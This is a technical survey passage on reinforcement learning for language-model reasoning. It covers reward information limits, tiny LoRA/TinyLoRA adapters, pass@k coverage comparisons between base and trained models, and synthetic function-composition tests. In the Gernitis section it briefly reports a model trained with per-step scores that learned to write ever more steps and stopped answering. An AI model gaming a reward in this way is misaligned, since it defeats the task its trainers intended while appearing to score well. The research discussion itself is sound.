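A more detailed reward can also carry more information. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) gives upper limits of 3.3 bits for a mark from 1 to 10, 16 bits for a 16-bit number, and about 17,600 bits for 1,024 tokens of written feedback. The last figure assumes that every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 is equally likely. Real comments are far more predictable, and at one bit per token they would hold about 1,000 bits. Thinking Machines Lab cautions that the figure of one bit per attempt may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A model trained to predict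 how its environment responds could learn more from each attempt.

Keeping the best of several trained versions adds little information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* proves that choosing among N finished models conveys at most log₂ N bits, or three bits for eight models. But the paper also notes that a single bit can choose between a perfect model and a poor one, so the limit on information does not limit how much the choice can improve the result.

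### Training with a small adapter

If rewards carry so little information, a small number of adjustable weights should be enough to store it. Researchers can test this with an adapter, a small set of new weights that they add to a model while leaving the original ones unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces each weight matrix W with

$$W' = W + \gamma B A$$

where γ is a constant and B and A are the matrices that training adjusts. The rank is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so the adapter holds 8,192 weights. It can push the output of that layer along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

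Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on two sets of mathematics problems, the school-level GSM8K and the harder MATH. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, within the noise in the results. The rank-1 adapter had about 3 million weights. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per weight, so the adapter could hold roughly 19 times the 320,000 bits in the rewards.

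The researchers chose Llama because Alibaba had pre-trained its Qwen models on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning contributes. They then ran a larger experiment, with harder problems, on Qwen3-8B-Base. Adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning produced almost identical learning curves, and both kinds of training led the model to backtrack and check its own work.

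In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, small adapters kept up at first and then fell behind. Those of lower rank fell behind sooner, as one would expect if they were running out of capacity. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a library of training programs, now recommends small ranks for reinforcement learning on these grounds. *Tina* provides further support. Its models, trained by reinforcement learning with adapters on a base model with 1.5 billion weights, matched and sometimes beat other reasoning models built on the same base. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that an adapter could also reproduce R1-Zero's results, but has not shown it.

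An adapter's placement matters as well as its number of weights. Adapters on the attention layers, which move information between tokens, did worse than adapters of about the same size on the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. A small adapter might succeed because the model needs only a small change, regardless of how much information the reward carries.

Gernitis (2026), in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, tried to separate these explanations in a student project at Stanford. If the amount of information in the reward determined the necessary adapter size, richer rewards should require larger adapters. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO under three kinds of reward: one score for the final answer, a score for each reasoning step, and a score for each token based on the probability a larger teacher model assigned to it. Rank 1 matched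 full fine-tuning under all three. With answer scores, accuracy was 55.0% for rank 1 and 55.3% for full fine-tuning, and with token scores it was 42.7% and 42.0%.

This only somewhat weakens the claim that adapters work because rewards carry little information. Each run involved 1,600 attempts, so even a score for every token may not have provided enough information to fill the smallest adapter. The test had 100 problems, too few to reliably detect a difference of a few points.

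Extra bits in the reward did not help when they measured something other than whether the answer was correct. From a starting accuracy of 37.5%, the model gained more from one score per attempt, which measured correctness, than from one score per token, which measured resemblance to the teacher. With a score for each reasoning step, accuracy rose to about 48% and then fell to zero, because the model learned to write ever more steps and stopped giving answers.

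### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapter much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix by

$$\Delta W = U \Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in the original matrix and are computed by a standard decomposition before training starts. The matrices P are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to v_u, which many layers can share. When they do, changing one number shifts all of those layers at once, along directions the model already uses.

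The researchers applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, using the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. They tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and averaged the results over three random seeds. Before this training, the model solved 76% of problems outside the training set. Training 13 numbers with GRPO raised this to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning on example solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. It worked best with at least a million.

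Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The run included about 90,000 attempts, but everything the model kept from them had to fit into those 208 bits. Choosing the best of seven learning rates could add fewer than three more. The total is enough for about 20 of the ten-bit facts described earlier, so the model cannot have stored the answers to thousands of problems. The gain must come from a general change in how it used what it already had.

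The size of the gain is less certain. In another of the paper's comparisons, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%. Morris and colleagues took the higher figure from other researchers' work. The gap suggests that the starting score depends heavily on how researchers run the test, and that part of the 15-point gain may come from the model adapting to the test's format.

Results on harder problems make that explanation insufficient on its own. The researchers trained on 8,523 of the hardest problems in a collection that includes MATH, and tested on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The average scores, in per cent, were:

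| Model | Untrained | About 200 numbers | 100,000 to 130,000 numbers | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

The scores for the untrained models and for training all weights again come from the earlier work, so small differences between columns mean little. Some models evidently need a much larger change than others. Training just 196 numbers produced 87% of the gain from full training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 29% for Qwen2.5-7B-Math, where even training 100,352 numbers fell well short of full training.

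Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, and they hardly improved when fewer than five were trained. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. They also found that larger models needed fewer trainable numbers to approach their best score. Both patterns fit their suggestion that the model already contains the knowledge needed for the task and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer. All of these results concern mathematics.

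In the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, the example solutions came from outside the model, so supervised training also had to teach an unfamiliar way of writing. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might give different results. Training the same 13 numbers by rejection fine-tuning, which uses the model's own correct solutions, would show how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the text.

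### The case that reinforcement learning is inefficient

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gains from a given amount of computing in pre-training and in reinforcement learning. He estimates that late in pre-training, a model gains up to about 3 bits from each token. In reinforcement learning on long reasoning, it may write more than 10,000 tokens to gain one bit. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that an attempt runs to a million tokens, which would make the information available for the same computing around a millionth of what pre-training offers.

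Ord accepts that reinforcement learning has worked well despite this. He argues that it does so by teaching a narrow range of tasks in depth. Pre-training covered thousands of subjects that nobody was specifically targeting, so a better score on one test usually came with improvements elsewhere. He expects fewer of these wider improvements as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, and points to DeepMind's game-playing programs, where training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the number of bits. A change of 208 bits could affect one kind of problem or nearly everything a model does, and only tests on tasks it wasn't trained on can show which.

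Ord also acknowledges weaknesses in the argument. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn far less from either kind of training. Partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt. Most importantly, bits differ in value, and much of what a model could learn from the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty discussion board comment, is worth very little.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* offers separate evidence from actual training runs. It uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that multiplying the computing power for reinforcement learning by 10,000 improves a model as much as letting it use 100 times as much computing power when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability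 falls quickly.

The shortage of bits cannot by itself explain the poor scaling that Ord describes. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing as some other method, each tenfold increase in computing would still bring the same improvement. The returns would worsen only if the disadvantage grew during training, as it does when attempts get longer. For example, if attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times as much computing allows only 10 times as many steps.

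### What a few bits can select

Reinforcement learning often produces large gains from very little information. In the runs where Gernitis scored only the final answer, training on 1,600 attempts raised accuracy from 37.5% to about 53%. The scores for those attempts contained at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes.

This is likely because the base model already contains useful procedures and the reward only has to select among them. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely ways to approach algebra problems and one is reliable. Identifying that one takes about 10 bits, as many as the year of the obscure event, but it improves the model's answer to every algebra problem rather than to a single question.

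Most of the information in human text has little to do with whether a solution works. A textbook solution also reflects the author's wording, layout and choice of letters for variables, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on all of it alike. A reward, by contrast, measures success at the task. Morris and colleagues argue that this separates the useful features of an attempt from the rest, because over many attempts only the features that help the model succeed are correlated with high scores. Lucky answers make the separation less reliable.

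This account also explains why reinforcement learning depends so heavily on the base model. It can work quickly when the model already succeeds sometimes and needs only a small change. It could not feasibly teach a network its first language, because that takes an enormous amount of information and an untrained network would almost never produce anything worth rewarding. If earlier training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to 1%, each score carries almost 4,000 times as much information.

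Pass-or-fail rewards therefore cannot teach a model a large number of unrelated facts. If a model can state tens of thousands of facts after reinforcement learning that were entirely absent from its base model, they must have come from another source, such as search results or supervised fine-tuning.

The limit on information does leave plenty of room for new skills. Written instructions for long division take up a few hundred characters, and 40 kilobytes, the limit for the run of 320,000 attempts, could hold a program of a thousand lines. It is harder for the model to produce attempts good enough for the reward to reinforce. A rise in success from 1% to 70% on a whole class of problems fits within the information limit, as would solving problems that the base model never solved.

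## Comparing many samples before and after training

To test whether training enables a model to solve new problems, researchers give the base model and the trained model the same problems, let each make hundreds or thousands of attempts, and compare how many problems each solves at least once. If the base model catches up as the number of attempts grows, training probably made existing solutions more frequent. If the trained model stays ahead at every number of attempts, it may have learned to solve problems that the base model could not. This is the most widely used test in the dispute, and both sides rely on it.

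### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k attempts at each problem and see whether any is correct, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Yue and colleagues use a steadier estimate, which Mark Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021 for computer-written code. The model makes n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and c of them pass the check. The estimate for that problem is

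$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and the numerator is the number of those choices that contain only failures. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of those contain only failures. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over all problems.

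The formula above is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Putting the observed success rate, 20%, into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 49%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. A single estimate from the unbiased formula can still be noisy, especially when k equals n, because each problem then scores either 0 or 1. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so the right-hand end, which the claims about coverage rely on, is the least certain part of the curve.

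Average accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B, and the base model solves each in 2% of attempts. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The curves cross at about 35 attempts. A user who makes one attempt per problem would much prefer the trained model, even though it can no longer solve problem B. If it still solved B once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@256 would be 61%. Pass@256 can therefore fall when some solutions become rarer without disappearing.

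### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in three areas:

| Area | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights; Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
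| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Most of the trained models were public releases from other groups. In mathematics, training started from a purely pre-trained model. In the other two areas, it started from models that already followed instructions, because reinforcement learning on purely pre-trained models tends to be unstable there.

In almost every comparison, the trained model led at one attempt, but the base model overtook it after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark of 272 questions, many from physics, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128, or roughly 24 questions. Two models known for strong results on the American contest AIME 2024 began nearly 30% ahead of their base models and still fell behind as attempts increased. One was DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained with DAPO, an open-source variant of GRPO.

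The base and trained models solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained counterpart solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, a trained model solved one that its base model had not and missed four that its base model had solved. The programming results matter because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

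A model can reach the right answer to a math problem by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. On GSM8K, the base and trained models each had 25 problems that they answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. The researchers found at least one sound argument for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning. Among the hardest that remained, the base model had a sound argument for five of six and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they show that the base model's rare successes are not all guesses.

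Their next test asked whether the base model would plausibly write what the trained model writes. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_t is the model's probability for the token at position t, given the problem and the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. The base model gave the trained model's answers perplexities similar to those of its own most typical answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's reasoning.

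That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The test used two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide one decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model assigns a one-in-a-million probability, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write the solution.

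The comparison with distillation is more informative because it shows that the test can detect wider coverage when a model has gained it, at least from a teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by R1. Its curve stayed well above the base model's at every k, while a model trained from the same base by reinforcement learning fell behind the base at large k.

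Yue and colleagues also trained models themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and followed one GRPO run over time. The table gives results on the 821 problems they held back from training:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage fell mainly after the first 150 steps, which produced most of the gain in accuracy and lowered coverage by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4. Five other algorithms gave similar results after a short run, and one of them, Reinforce++, ended with coverage slightly above the base model's, at 69.7%.

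### Why rewards can sharpen without adding

The odds formula in Li and Liu's argument is part of a more general result, which explains why the base model might set a ceiling. In this theory, training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. For a given problem, let p₀(y) be the base model's probability of writing answer y, q(y) the trained model's, and R(y) the reward. The objective is

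$$\sum_y q(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

and the distribution that maximises it is

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

This is because the objective, written in terms of q*, is β log Z − β KL(q‖q*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when q equals q*.

So the best policy only sharpens the base policy, multiplying each answer's probability by e^(R/β) and then rescaling so that the total is 1. An answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. But if the base policy answers correctly 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1, then the probability of each correct answer is multiplied by e¹⁰, about 22,000, before rescaling, and the chance of a correct answer rises to 99.6%.

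The formula explains why training raises pass@k at small k, but not why it lowers pass@k at large k, although people sometimes cite it for both. Wu and colleagues prove that this reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, which is never below 1, so pass@k cannot fall for any k. In the example with problems A and B, the ideal update would raise both from 2% to 99.8%, so something else must cause the loss of B.

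Two features of real training are likely candidates. All problems share one set of weights, so a change that helps with one problem can make the working approach to another less likely. Training also uses a limited number of attempts. At a success rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight contain no success, and a problem that happens to yield an early success starts improving before the others. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower than it was without the penalty, a result the ideal formula gives no reason to expect.

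The formula also doesn't set an absolute ceiling, because a language model gives every answer some chance, however small. In practice, the limit depends on whether a correct answer turns up during training, which the formula doesn't include.

### Gains and losses, question by question

Wu and colleagues applied their question-by-question sorting to eight trained models, with up to 8,192 attempts per question, though only 256 in the OLMo comparison. Their counts were:

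| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
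| Kangheng-OVR-7B (images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, since even two identical models would differ in which of the hardest questions they solved. If each model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, exactly one of them will solve it in 47% of tests of that size. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so a split of 48 gains to 175 losses is far too uneven to be accidental. But chance would produce a split like Phi4's 16 to 23 about a third of the time, and one like OLMo's about one time in seven. The net loss is therefore well established for the ProRL, Skywork and AceReason models and uncertain for the other three.

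Wu and colleagues also compared DAPO with supervised fine-tuning, using the same base model and dataset. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher at one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher at 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%). DAPO lost coverage on four of six mathematics benchmarks and gained it on the two AIME sets, while supervised fine-tuning lost coverage on none. Supervised fine-tuning, like distillation, had worked solutions to copy, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of outside examples than for any defect in rewards.

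### Training for longer

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues objected that researchers had been judging runs that were too short. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), they argued that most experiments end after a few hundred steps, before a model can explore enough to develop new ways of reasoning. Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-weight model, distilled from R1, for much longer and on more kinds of task. To keep the model from settling on a few habitual answers, they used a KL penalty, replaced the reference model with the current one from time to time, and adapted GRPO's clipping and choice of problems.

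Replacing the reference model, as R1-Zero's researchers also did, loosens the limit set by the penalty. If each round reached the ideal balance between reward and penalty, the rewards would add up, and after m rounds the multiplier for a correct answer would be e^(m/β) instead of e^(1/β).

ProRL's case rested partly on puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym that its developers had singled out as hard for the base model. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested some of them with far more attempts:

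| Puzzle | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Base, at largest k | ProRL, at largest k | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph with 20 vertices | 0% | 88.1% | 90.1% | 100% | 4,096 |
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18.0% | 100% | 100% | 8,192 |
| Boxnet, with answers in a data format | 2.4% | 9.7% | 34.5% | 49.2% | 16,384 |
| Transforming rows of digits | 1.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% | 68.0% | 2,048 |
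| Family relationships | 14.0% | 84.0% | 100% | 88.0% | 1,024 |
| Power functions | 46.5% | 62.4% | 100% | 90.1% | 1,024 |

The base model can solve most of the graph colouring puzzles if given enough attempts. It solved none in one or two attempts, a quarter with 128, and 90% with 4,096. Whether ProRL learned something new there depends on how many attempts are allowed, but its rise from 0% to 88% in single attempts is a large change. Boxnet is better evidence of wider coverage, because ProRL still led after 16,384 attempts. It needed only about 512 attempts to match the base model's score at 16,384.

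The bottom two rows show tasks where training reduced coverage. On power functions, ProRL stayed at 90.1% from its eighth attempt through its 1,024th, while the base model solved every problem within 32 attempts. A single long training run can evidently widen coverage on some tasks and narrow it on others.

Yang Chen and colleagues gave another reply, on programming, in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025). They reported that their model kept its lead over its base model up to 1,024 attempts, most clearly on version 6 of LiveCodeBench. Wu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight model on that benchmark with 2,048 attempts and found that the lead had disappeared. The trained model solved 63.4% of the problems and the base model 64.1%, a difference of one problem.

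### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

If the base model catches up by reaching right answers through faulty reasoning, the crossing is weak evidence about reasoning ability. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning. It uses the same estimator, but c counts only attempts with both a correct answer and correct reasoning.

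They applied it to DAPO-Qwen-32B and its base model, with up to 1,024 attempts. People could not read that many solutions, so they used a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each one several times. On plain pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k. The 2025 result is more convincing because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorised the answers.

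The trained model had little or no advantage on the other three benchmarks. The base model needed relatively few samples to find sound solutions to most problems in MATH500 and AMC 2023, and training did not improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that this was because Minerva has physics questions and free-form answers, while DAPO's training problems were purely mathematical and had whole-number answers.

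Wen and colleagues also offer a reason why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and a fifth of the attempts are sound. The average score is 0.26. In a large group, GRPO then gives sound attempts an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though the checker scores only the answer. The argument holds whenever sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. It applies to the training problems, and Wen and colleagues accept that it does not guarantee improvement on other problems. Even on the training problems, flawed reasoning persisted. After 180 steps of their own DAPO run, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed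 reasoning.

The AIME result depends on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and found the same pattern whether they required one, a majority or all of the verdicts to be favourable. A judge trained on long, explicit solutions might still penalise a base model for skipping steps. It could also err in the base model's favour. If 20 of the model's solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and the judge wrongly passes 5% of flawed solutions, there is a 64% chance that it passes at least one. The study covers only one pair of models. It is good evidence that plain pass@k overstates what this base model could do on AIME, but it doesn't overturn the programming results, where guessing contributes almost nothing.

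### Does coverage shrink first and grow later?

Yao and colleagues tried to reconcile the two camps by arguing that they had looked at different stages of training. Their analysis follows a single choice of token. Let π(v) be the probability of choosing token v, Â(v) its advantage, Ā the average advantage of all tokens weighted by their probabilities, and η the learning rate. The score that the softmax turns into a probability then changes on average by

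$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\, \pi(v)\, \bigl(\hat{A}(v) - \bar{A}\bigr)$$

Because the update is multiplied by π(v), a token chosen once in 1,000 times gets a much smaller update than one chosen half the time, even if the rarer token is better.

They illustrate this with three actions: a familiar one that earns a moderate reward, a rare one that earns a higher reward, and a familiar one that earns nothing. At first, the familiar rewarded action becomes more likely at the expense of the unrewarded one, and the rare action's probability hardly changes. Yao and colleagues identify this stage with shrinking coverage. Once the familiar rewarded action dominates, its probability rises more slowly, and the rare action scores above the group's average whenever it is sampled. The rare action then takes over, and coverage can grow.

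The mechanism works only if the rare action gets more reward than the familiar one. This can happen partway through a solution, when the rare step leads to the right answer more often. Two complete solutions that both score 1 get the same reward, so the mechanism can't favor the rarer one, and if every solution in a group succeeds, the advantages are all zero. The mechanism also doesn't help with a problem the model never solves, unless something else, such as practice on easier problems first, makes a success likely enough to appear.

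The evidence for the second stage is indirect. Yao and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, on a set of mathematics problems. Entropy fell and stayed low under plain GRPO, but fell and then rose under three modified algorithms. They did not track coverage during training. At the end, plain GRPO matched its base model at 256 attempts on two mathematics benchmarks and solved 22 AIME 2024 problems, compared with the base model's 20, so a loss of coverage isn't inevitable.

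When researchers have tracked coverage during training, it has tended to fall as training continued. Wu and colleagues measured pass@256 every 30 steps in a 300-step run. On AIME 2025, it rose from 70% to 73%, then ended at 67%. On OlympiadBench, the number of gained questions fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number of lost questions grew from 22 to 61. These runs are too short to rule out a later recovery. ProRL was meant to produce one through longer training, but its two versions lost more questions than they gained.

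### How the comparison misleads

The test has several weaknesses, and they don't all favour the same side. Lucky guesses favour whichever model gives more varied answers, usually the base model. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the base model scored 100% at 256 attempts on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-c and MMLU-Pro, only because it eventually named every option. The model trained with GRPO scored 90.6% on MMLU-Pro, more likely because it had settled on a wrong option for about a tenth of the questions and no longer guessed than because it had lost coverage.

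Prompts and answer formats tend to favour the trained model, which has learned what the checker accepts. Wu and colleagues found that the base model wrote correct dice probabilities as typeset fractions when the checker required plain ones such as 3/4, and wrote rows of digits without the required spaces. They rewrote the instructions and made the checker more tolerant before scoring any answers. Without such changes, a base model can score zero on a task it can do, and training that teaches only formatting will appear to have taught a new skill.

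Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Yue and colleagues found that their base model deteriorated above a temperature of 1.0 while the trained model hardly changed, so a high setting would have favored the trained model. They used 0.6 for both. A shared low setting favors the base model, because the trained model's outputs are less varied and it gains less from repeated attempts. To see how much this mattered, they raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lost diversity at a given temperature explains only part of the gap.

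A limit on output length can cut off one model more than the other. On AIME 2024, ProRL's base model averaged 16,363 tokens per attempt, while ProRL averaged 7,786. Wu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. Under a limit of 16,384, which Yue and colleagues used for their own models, many of that base model's attempts would have ended before the answer. Models given the same number of attempts can also use very different numbers of tokens. On the same contest, DAPO-Qwen-32B averaged 6,908 tokens per attempt and its base model 1,247, so the base model could make five attempts with the tokens DAPO-Qwen-32B used for one.

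Some benchmarks leave almost nothing to gain. ProRL's base model solved 99.6% of MATH500 with 8,192 attempts, so training could have added only two questions but could have lost 498. Comparing rates is therefore fairer than comparing counts. Across all the benchmarks, the second version of ProRL solved 48 of the 841 questions that its base model had failed (5.7%) and failed 175 of the 2,563 that the base model had solved (6.8%). Coverage still fell overall, but the raw counts make discovery look rarer than it was. Tasks built so that the base model starts near zero avoid this problem.

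Finally, a small k can make sharpening look like a new skill. On the dice puzzles, ProRL's coverage at 32 attempts was 100%, compared with 10% for the base model, but the difference had disappeared by 8,192 attempts.

### A protocol

1. Choose the largest k before sampling, and say what it stands for, such as the number of attempts per problem during training or the most a user would pay for. Report the whole curve up to it.
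2. Use problems published after the base model's training data ended, with answers that are hard to guess. Check that the base model leaves a good number of them unsolved.
3. Tune the prompt and temperature separately for each model on spare problems, and accept any correct answer whatever its format.
4. Set the length limit high enough that few attempts reach it, and report tokens as well as attempts.
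5. Draw at least twice as many attempts as the largest k, so that the end of the curve doesn't rest on a single draw.
6. List the problems gained and lost. Then compare two separate batches from the base model in the same way, to see how much turnover chance produces.
7. Have someone who doesn't know which model wrote a solution read the reasoning behind the rare successes, above all on the gained and lost problems.
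8. Where possible, include a model distilled from a stronger teacher. If even that model shows no wider coverage, the benchmark probably cannot detect it.

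## Testing for new skills on tasks built for the purpose

When a base model fails a problem a thousand times, researchers can't tell from the failures whether it lacks one of the steps, makes too many errors along the way, or never combines the steps. Outsiders also usually can't check what was in its pre-training data, because few developers publish it, and even a new contest problem may closely resemble one in an old textbook. Some researchers therefore build tasks from invented operations. They teach a model each operation and choose which combinations it sees before and during reinforcement learning.

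Researchers usually start from a model that another organisation pre-trained, so they only partly control what it has been trained on. The pre-training data does not include the invented operations, but it does include a great many programs and worked calculations in which one step uses the result of the previous one.

### Twenty-five functions with meaningless names

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 short functions that transform a string of letters, and gave them names such as func_15 and func_16. The function func_16 deletes any letter that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts brackets around every letter, so func_15(func_16("abb")) gives «a»«b». A problem's level is the number of functions it nests. Because the names don't indicate what the functions do, a model that has never seen the definitions can solve even a level 1 problem only by luck.

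The researchers taught the single functions first. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50,000 single-function problems with the definition in the prompt, and had it answer each one ten times. They dropped the problems it always got right and kept its correct answers to the others. Then they deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, about 116,000 in total. In this variant of rejection fine-tuning, the model has to store the definitions in its weights because the training prompts no longer include them.

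The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, hiding the definitions and giving each final answer a single score. They divided the functions into two sets, trained on problems from one and tested on problems from the other. The model had learned every test function during the earlier fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning had never rewarded it for using them, alone or together.

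After training that included two-function problems, accuracy at level 3 rose from about 5% to about 30%, and at level 4 from 1% to 15%, although no training problem nested more than two functions. Two other ways of training the same starting model did much worse:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
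| Rejection fine-tuning on two functions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

The top row shows the model after reinforcement learning on single functions, when it applied one function correctly about 90% of the time. If it had applied each function in turn with that accuracy, it would have solved about 81% of two-function problems (0.9²) and 73% of three-function problems (0.9³). It solved far fewer of both, so its weakness lay in combining the functions.

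Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to level 3 problems by type of error. For the starting model and both weaker forms of training, more than half of the failures came from ignoring the nesting altogether, for example by working out one function and stopping. Most of the rest came from misreading how the functions fitted together. The model trained on pairs never ignored the nesting, and in 55% of its answers it followed the right plan but made an error in carrying out a single function.

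The model still did worse as it had to combine more functions. Its 64% success rate on pairs would correspond to 80% per function, which predicts 51% for three functions and 41% for four. The actual rates were 27% and about 15%. Longer strings may explain part of the shortfall, since some functions double or mirror the text and leave more letters for the next one to process.

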